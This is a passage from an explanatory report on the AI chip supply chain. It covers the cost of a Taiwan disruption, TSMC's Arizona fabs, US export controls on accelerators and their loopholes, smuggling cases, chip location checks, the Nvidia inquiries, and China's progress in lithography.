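Existing accelerators would keep running, so AI services wouldn't shut down. The immediate loss would be growth in computing capacity. At 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month, 12 large packages per wafer and a 97% yield, each month without packaging would mean about 1.5 million fewer accelerators. Extra HBM from South Korea couldn't make up for that.

Start-ups that rent chips by the hour would probably suffer first, as cloud companies kept capacity for themselves and for customers with long contracts. Labs whose plans depend on chips that TSMC hasn't made yet would come next. OpenAI is counting on its own Jalapeño chip and AMD's MI455X in 2027, and Anthropic has also ordered the MI455X. No fab outside Taiwan could make the MI455X's 2nm dies without a long redesign. Google would be safer, since it already owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

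Labs could protect their paying customers for a while by taking chips away from research. Anthropic, which uses most of its compute for research, has a lot to reassign. This would delay the next generation of models well before today's services got worse.

### How large would the economic loss be?

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the US and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. China's GDP would fall by 11%, the US's by 6.6% and South Korea's by 23%. A year-long blockade would cost the world 5.3% of GDP, which works out at about $5.9 trillion.

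The model starts from the chips. Without Taiwan, the world loses 62% of its cutting-edge logic capacity and 31% of its less advanced capacity. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories can't finish a product if one chip is missing, so in a blockade the output of advanced electronics falls by 60% and that of cars and other chip-using goods by 30%. These industries produce 5.3% of the world's output (the match with the total loss is a coincidence), so the direct loss is

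5.3% × 30% to 60% = 1.6% to 3.2% of world output.

The rest comes from their suppliers, from tariffs and from falling markets. The war scenario adds a complete halt to trade between the US and China, disrupted ports across East Asia and a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Other estimates of a blockade's cost are much lower. The Institute for Economics and Peace puts the loss at $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a year-long blockade would cost chip-using industries about $1.6 trillion, a figure that the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* repeats.

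| Estimate | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | about $5.9 trillion | $10.6 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | $2.7 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Rhodium Group | $1.6 trillion, chip-using industries only | not estimated |

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. Rhodium Group calls its analysis "conservative and partial" because it leaves out knock-on effects, sanctions and military escalation. Bloomberg's figures could be too high because it assumes that both crises last a year, although it thinks a war of a few months is plausible and that a blockade would end much sooner. Stockpiles would also reduce the losses. But Bloomberg says its model may understate a market crash because share prices now depend so heavily on AI.

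Bloomberg Economics considers war unlikely for now. The most likely of its five scenarios is a rise in tension that costs the world 0.2% of GDP.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter an attack?

Supporters of the "silicon shield" argument say the prospect of this damage protects Taiwan, because China would hurt its own economy by attacking and the US would have a strong reason to intervene. Bloomberg's figures support the first reason, since China loses more than the US in both a blockade and a war.

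The Council on Foreign Relations article *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* says that chips matter far less to Beijing than this argument assumes, because China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry and would attack only after accepting the economic cost. The article opposes proposals to destroy the fabs in a war, but its reasoning also applies to the shield. It shows that chips are unlikely to be the reason for an attack, though a loss of a tenth of GDP could still affect the timing.

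Export controls may also have weakened the shield. They deny Chinese labs the best accelerators that TSMC makes, so Chinese labs would lose less computing power from a halt than American labs would. If Beijing came to see AI as decisive, it might count the damage to American labs as a benefit of an attack, though there is no public evidence that it reasons this way.

Commentators also disagree about whether TSMC weakens Taiwan's "silicon shield" by building factories abroad. Modern Diplomacy's *The ‘Silicon Drain’* (2025) argues that it does, and that the loss of skilled people matters more than where the factories are. If the US could make its own chips, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that American factories tied to Taiwanese production give the US more reason to prevent a disruption.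 That is convincing as long as the American plants need Taiwan's engineers, packaging and newest processes, but less so if they could run without them.

Chip production won't be able to move out of Taiwan for years. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years, according to 张, so about 70% of the new plants will be on the island. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* reports that Taiwan also passed a law in 2025 that bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process overseas.

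### How much has moved to Arizona?

TSMC has one fab running near Phoenix, Arizona, and several more under way. It broke ground on its fifth there on 4 December 2026. At the ceremony, President Trump put the company's investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The equipment dates in the table come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. The packaging target comes from a TSMC executive who spoke to Reuters, as quoted in *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*.

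| Plant | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4nm | Running, and profitable | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3nm | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2nm and A16 (1.6nm class) | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fabs 4 and 5 | 2nm or newer | Early construction | No date announced |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |

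TSMC's first Arizona fab has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. That answers an early doubt about whether TSMC could make advanced chips in the US. The cost is also bearable. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026. On its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, that would be about $0.9 billion. It expects the reduction to grow to three or four points as more American fabs open.

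TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's output, but Apple says the site is making more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. If a wafer holds about 500 working phone chips, that takes about 200,000 wafers a year, or 17,000 a month. According to Epoch AI, the world made about 317,000 wafers a month at 3nm and 5nm in 2025. Apple's chips from Arizona would equal roughly 5% of that. TSMC expects the whole Arizona campus to eventually produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month.

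Even 17,000 wafers a month from Arizona would matter to AI labs, because accelerators used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, or 38,000 a month. Arizona could have made nearly half of the accelerator dies that year if it had made nothing for Apple. But the newest accelerators need 3nm or 2nm processes, which Arizona can't yet provide.

Packaging is the bigger obstacle. TSMC has no CoWoS line in Arizona, so dies from Phoenix that need CoWoS still have to go to Taiwan. In a blockade, they could go only to the few rival packagers able to handle them. Intel's EMIB is the most likely substitute, but a customer would have to design the package for it in advance. Until TSMC opens its own packaging plant there, Arizona protects the supply of phone chips much better than the supply of accelerators.

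Later plans may not fully correct this. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs but only two packaging plants in the full programme. TSMC said in July that the new money would also pay for packaging, but gave no number or schedule. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that the company is turning the small Taiwanese city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

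### Samsung, Intel and Japan

Labs could also turn to other foundries. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that several American companies were talking to Samsung and Intel. Samsung can pay for expansion with its memory profits, and the US government is a shareholder in Intel. But Samsung was still working on its 2nm yields in mid-2026, and Intel's chief executive said in June that Intel would keep buying advanced chips from TSMC, according to the newspaper that published Wang's report. Wei, who is not a neutral judge, called Samsung's hope of catching up within ten years a "pipe dream" and said Samsung had set the same goal 20 years earlier.

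TSMC plans to make 3nm chips at its second Japanese fab in 2028. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government backing, made its first 2nm test transistors in July 2025 and was then aiming for volume production in 2027. It has never produced chips in volume, so a lab couldn't count on it for accelerators before the end of the decade.

Fabs in Japan and South Korea would help after an earthquake in Taiwan, but less in a war, which in Bloomberg's scenario also damages shipping from both countries. Fabs in the US would be the most useful alternatives in that case.

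### Subsidies, tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

Direct grants explain little of the move. The US government proposed up to $6.6 billion for TSMC in Arizona, according to a headline in Design & Reuse's *TSMC Announces Updates for TSMC Arizona*. That amount is 2.5% of the $265 billion TSMC now plans to spend. A tax credit is worth far more. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35% of the cost of eligible chip plants and equipment, for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. TSMC started construction on its fifth fab less than four weeks before that deadline. In August 2025 the government also converted grants it had promised Intel into a stake of about 10%.

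Tariffs add pressure to move production to the United States, though so far more as a threat. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. It exempts chips imported to build up the American technology supply chain, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), so it gives American data centres little reason to prefer chips made in Arizona. According to the White House proclamation, the commerce secretary recommended a second, broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

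In the same month, the US and Taiwan agreed on how such a tariff would apply to Taiwanese chipmakers. Taiwan's companies promised to invest $250 billion in the US, and its government promised another $250 billion in credit to support them, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. In return, the US lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and offered chipmakers a tariff-free quota. A company building a US fab could import 2.5 times its planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and 1.5 times its new capacity afterwards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. to Cut Tariffs on Imports from Taiwan* (2026).

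For a fab planned at 20,000 wafers a month, the quota would be 50,000 during construction and 30,000 afterward. A company that wanted to keep the larger quota would have to start another fab. Even after construction, Taiwan could still supply 60% of the company's tariff-free sales in the US, so the deal rewards partial relocation without requiring production to leave Taiwan.

The quota has no effect without a broad chip tariff, which the two governments had left unresolved in late May 2026, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*. In *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce credits the January deal for TSMC's latest expansion. Wei credits demand from American customers, who had already pressed TSMC to open its second Arizona fab sooner, according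 to Focus Taiwan (2026). Both probably contributed, but customers' orders are a firmer commitment than a tariff, which a later president can drop.

### More fabs, more places to monitor

A second complete supply chain, with dies, memory and packaging, would make an interruption in Taiwan much less dangerous. It would also make AI chips harder to control, because inspectors would have more plants to watch. They could find the fabs easily, since fabs are too large to hide and still depend on ASML's machines, but getting governments to agree on controls would be harder. Today Taiwan and the US could together restrict most of the world's accelerators, but they would also need Japan and South Korea if fabs there began making accelerators in volume.

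## How do export controls use the chokepoints, and what have they achieved?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024, it added restrictions on the memory used with these chips. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, but American companies design them and sell tools that TSMC needs to make them.

### How does American law reach a factory in Taiwan?

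The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods that companies need a licence to send to certain countries. It also announces how it will judge applications. Under a presumption of denial it refuses nearly all of them, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each one. A separate Entity List names foreign organizations that suppliers need a licence to sell to, and has included Huawei since 2019.

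The foreign direct product rule extends these requirements to goods made in other countries. It applies if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory was made with such technology. American firms sell so many of the world's chipmaking tools that practically every advanced fab falls under the rule. TSMC has a strong reason to obey it, because its fabs couldn't run for long without American spare parts and software.

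The US has mostly tried to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls of their own, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could take many of the Chinese orders that American companies gave up. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the export licence in 2019 under American pressure. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September 2023 the Netherlands did the same for the better of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology than EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips.

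Chinese fabs stocked up on chipmaking machines in the months between the American controls and the allied ones. China accounted for 46% of ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024. The machines it bought then still work, so later restrictions can only limit new purchases, spare parts and servicing.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

| Date | US measure |
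|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that combine fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, and for tools going to advanced Chinese fabs |
| October 2023 | Limits on arithmetic alone; licences for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| December 2024 | Licences for HBM and for more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of AI chips (the AI Diffusion Rule); stricter customer checks by foundries |
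| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Nvidia got around the first rule within months by selling Chinese customers the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by dropping the link-speed test.

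The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It set the bandwidth limit at two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory package, low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. The rule also applies to Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea. It exempted toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands from some of its new provisions on foreign-made products because those countries had their own controls.

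The most ambitious export control never took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May 2025 but did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

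In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change in November during a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until it ends, a listed company can often buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

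### What does the performance limit leave out?

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

Multiplying by the number of bits puts different formats on one scale. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and half as many 16-bit ones, so both give the same result:

H100, 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H100, 16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

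H20, 8-bit: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The 2023 rule required a licence to export any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or above. It also covered weaker chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. One of these lower limits began at a TPP of 2,400. Another began at 1,600 but applied only to chips with at least 3.2 points of TPP per square millimetre. Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 2.9 points per square millimetre, to fall just below both limits.

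TPP doesn't count memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more of it than the H100 had:

| Chip | TPP | HBM | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

The effect depends on the job. Take a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, which fits on either an H20 or an H100. When the chip writes an answer for one user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token:

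H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens a second

The H20 writes answers 19% faster than the H100, but it loses this lead once it serves more than about 44 users at a time (ignoring their KV caches), because arithmetic then limits its speed. It is also slower at reading prompts. A prompt of 8,000 tokens requires about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take the H100 0.6 seconds and the H20 3.8 seconds. Overall, the 2023 rule restricted training much more than inference, just as inference was becoming more important because of reasoning models, which write long chains of text before they answer.

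### The reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its links to other chips or a combination of the two. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July it said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the administration agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities had questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it, so sales never recovered.

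President Trump went much further in December 2025 and offered China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so BIS now limits bandwidth too. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Rubin does not, because its TPP is almost seven times the limit.

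Exporters must protect American orders and show that the buyer screens its customers and will keep out unauthorized remote users. An independent laboratory must also test samples of each shipment in the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia had to route its chips through the US, where the government collected a 25% import tariff.

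Fewer chips have reached China under the policy than either side expected. On 14 July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing let in a limited number the following month. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

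In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, puts sales for the quarter to 25 October at $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Kress gave no reason. Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

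These figures don't fit together well. $2.4 billion buys about 90,000 chips at an assumed $27,000 each, and Nvidia had exported very few before July. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or fewer than 600,000 are there.

The January policy still appears to be in force for direct sales. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to that policy. An American company can still apply to sell H200 chips to China, but it needs Beijing's consent as well as a US licence.

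### Smuggling

A buyer in a third country can order accelerators legally and send them on to China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Warehouse workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers get into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the 2024 total was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal about 14% of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, a total that excludes smuggled chips.

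The best-known open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that investigators suspect of sending Nvidia chips on to China. The Commerce Department began examining it in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. No charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion.

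### The dies that reached Huawei

The largest known leak came through TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and it halted those deliveries. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies. A finished 910B has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so two million could equal around 650,000 H100s if Huawei found memory for them all and packaged every one successfully. That is several times the median estimate for a year's smuggling. Foundries ship in bulk, so a single failure by one can matter more than hundreds of smugglers.

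TSMC could see the design but not the product Huawei would build around it. BIS responded in January 2025 by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic die is for a restricted AI chip unless good evidence shows otherwise. This evidence can be, for example, BIS's approval of the designer or a trusted packager's confirmation that the chip has too few transistors to be a restricted AI chip. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

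### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network isn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent its accelerators to a lab in Beijing.

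Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a licence to buy controlled chips for a data centre it owns abroad, such as one in Malaysia. Exporters began to doubt this after the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, so the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country.

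The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In terms of chips, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 = 86 Rubins.

One 72-GPU Rubin rack stays under the limit, but two exceed it. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese lab can still rent enough compute for research and small services but not for a frontier model. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to split a large cluster into small contracts.

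Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Its weak point is that a Chinese lab could rent through a company that hides its owner, and the supplier would be liable only if it knew, or had good reason to suspect, who the customer was.

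The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of Commerce, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This arrangement was unusual and came while Congress was questioning Commerce's handling of Nvidia.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

Inspectors can't visit every data centre often, so several lawmakers want chips to report their own location. In the simplest method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so

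maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. The real distance is much shorter, because light in optical fibre travels only about 200,000 km a second and the chip needs time to sign. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

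The test can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because a congested network may also cause one. Officials would then have to repeat the test, use a closer server or send an inspector. A smuggler can't make a distant chip reply sooner, and relaying the messages only adds delay. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in another device in Singapore and have that device reply instead.

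The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting diversion. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among location signals, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections are only "periodic", so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, and short-notice visits would fix the problem.

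Industry's position is less clear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine. Tracking could also reduce its sales, since the Chinese authorities cited American tracking proposals when they questioned the company about the H20.

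The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A proposed Senate amendment to that bill would require similar security features and ban exports of the most powerful chips to countries of concern, according to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

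### Huang's resignation and the inquiries in Congress

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason. Four days earlier, Huang had admitted to an affair, and news reports identified the other person as an executive at Megaspeed. *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies had concluded this executive was passing information to Beijing. The Times and Reuters also reported affairs with two Nvidia employees. The spying allegation comes from unnamed officials, and nobody has publicly shown that Huang knew of any such link or gave away secrets.

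On the day Huang resigned, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia. They are the senior Democrats on the two committees that oversee taxes and tariffs. Their letter, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), tells the Commerce Department to keep its records on three subjects:

- the national-security investigation of chip imports that led to the 25% tariff
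- the approval of Nvidia's export licences
- the department's communications with or about Nvidia and Huang

Wyden and Neal argue that the tariff was really a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. Their argument is plausible because the H200s entered the country only to be re-exported, but no court has ruled on it. They also ask whether politics influenced the licences. According to the letter, Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million to Trump's favoured projects, such as the White House ballroom, and Trump approved the sales after reportedly learning of the relationship.

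The letter also accuses the Commerce Department of careless checks. It cites New York Times reports that officials approved sales to Chinese companies with military ties, some of which had no physical presence at their listed addresses. The reports also say that officials suspended the Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia contacted them. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

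Other House Democrats opened an inquiry on 20 November into whether Nvidia received special treatment in the Megaspeed case. Republicans are investigating too. The chairs of three House committees asked to interview Huang on 1 December, and Senate and House committees summoned Huang, Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to hearings that month, Mollenkamp reports. The Republican inquiries could produce more evidence at first, because the majority party can issue subpoenas. Wyden and Neal could only ask for documents in November, but control of Congress changes in January.

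### Have the controls worked?

Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world's total and about a fifth of what Google had. The controls can't explain the whole gap, because Chinese companies also spend less. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. Google's parent company spent more than that on data centres and other equipment in 2025 alone. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the best chips, but how much more is unknown.

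Prices are more direct evidence of scarcity. In July 2025 the Financial Times found sellers in China offering racks of eight smuggled B200s for about $489,000, roughly 50% more than in the United States. A premium of that size means that buyers couldn't get enough chips legally, but that a lab with money could still get some.

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than the leading closed models had. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20% or less. Developers may exaggerate a shortage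 to excuse a weaker model, but DeepSeek gained little by disclosing its model's weakness.

Export controls have held back Chinese models less than the gap in hardware would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Chinese labs have made up for some of the missing hardware with efficient designs such as DeepSeek's, and they can learn from published research and from American models' answers. A lab can catch up in quality with far less compute than the leader used, but serving hundreds of millions of people or running thousands of agents at once is much harder without the chips.

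Supporters of the controls care most about the total amount of compute, so they see selling the H200 as giving away in months an advantage that took years to build. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, the chips would add about 60% to the compute Chinese companies had at the end of 2025.

Nvidia argues that the controls hand a protected market to its Chinese competitors. In May 2025 Huang called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese developers write for Huawei's chips instead of CUDA, Nvidia also loses outside programmers who make its products better.

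Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. If Huawei won all of it and kept half as gross profit, it would gain about $25 billion a year, as much as its research budget in 2024. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right.

Events since 2025 have weakened it, though. Washington offered China the H20 and then the far better H200, and both times Beijing held its own companies back from buying them. China had been subsidizing chipmakers since 2014, long before the controls. It seems determined to build up Huawei whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell, so looser controls would probably win back only part of the market. Tighter controls may still speed up Huawei's growth, but only as far as Chinese fabs can make the chips, and the controls on tools and HBM limit that production more than a lack of customers does.

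## How far can China replace what it cannot buy?

China makes something at every step of the AI chip supply chain, but its fabs still depend on foreign lithography machines and its memory makers have only begun to produce HBM. Even with stockpiled foreign parts, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

### How can older machines print 7nm chips?

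The best lithography machines in Chinese fabs are immersion scanners, which shine deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a thin layer of water. The narrowest line a scanner can print in one exposure is

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens handles. Engineers can lower the factor k with better masks and films, but not below 0.25. With an aperture of 1.35 and a k of 0.28, the limit on line width is about 40 nanometres. A 7nm-class chip needs lines about half that wide (node names stopped matching real dimensions long ago).

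Fabs get round the limit by multipatterning, which builds one layer from several exposures. They print every second line, then shift the pattern and print the lines in between. In another version, they coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the line, which leaves two narrower lines of film.

Each exposure needs its own mask and round of coating and etching. A layer with four exposures occupies the scanner about four times as long as a layer with one, so the fab needs more scanners for the same output. The patterns also have to line up. If the lines and gaps are 20 nanometres wide and the second pattern lands 5 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 15 and 25 nanometres, and neighbouring lines may touch. Every extra step can also spoil some dies. If 20 extra steps each ruin 1% of them, about 82% survive (0.99²⁰).

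SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes its most advanced chips this way. Its newest process in mass production, a third-generation 7nm node called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. The policy journal American Affairs reports that SMIC has been under pressure to use ASML's machines beyond their intended limits to make Huawei's chips, often with low and inconsistent yields.

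### China's own lithography machines

Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Chinese-made immersion DUV scanners are only now arriving. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says a state-backed company will deliver about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship 130 in 2026. The Chinese machines are less reliable and still contain some critical Japanese parts.

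The AI Futures Project had predicted a month earlier that Chinese-made immersion machines would not be in large-scale 7nm production until the mid-2030s. It matched the best Chinese prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007, then added the 8 to 11 years that ASML and TSMC needed to get from there to 7nm. The new deliveries don't refute this forecast, because nobody has shown the Chinese machines making 7nm chips in volume. But the forecast relies on a single precedent, so it could easily be wrong by several years.

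China's EUV machines are still prototypes. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project, with Huawei heavily involved, had built one partly from second-hand ASML components. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that it still hadn't made any by August 2026.

Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source in October. ASML's first machines for volume production used sources of about 250 watts, so a scanner with the Chinese source would need roughly 17 times as long for each exposure. Langdao Silex expects to commercialize its source in three to five years, but a complete machine also needs mirrors, a wafer stage and years of testing in a fab.

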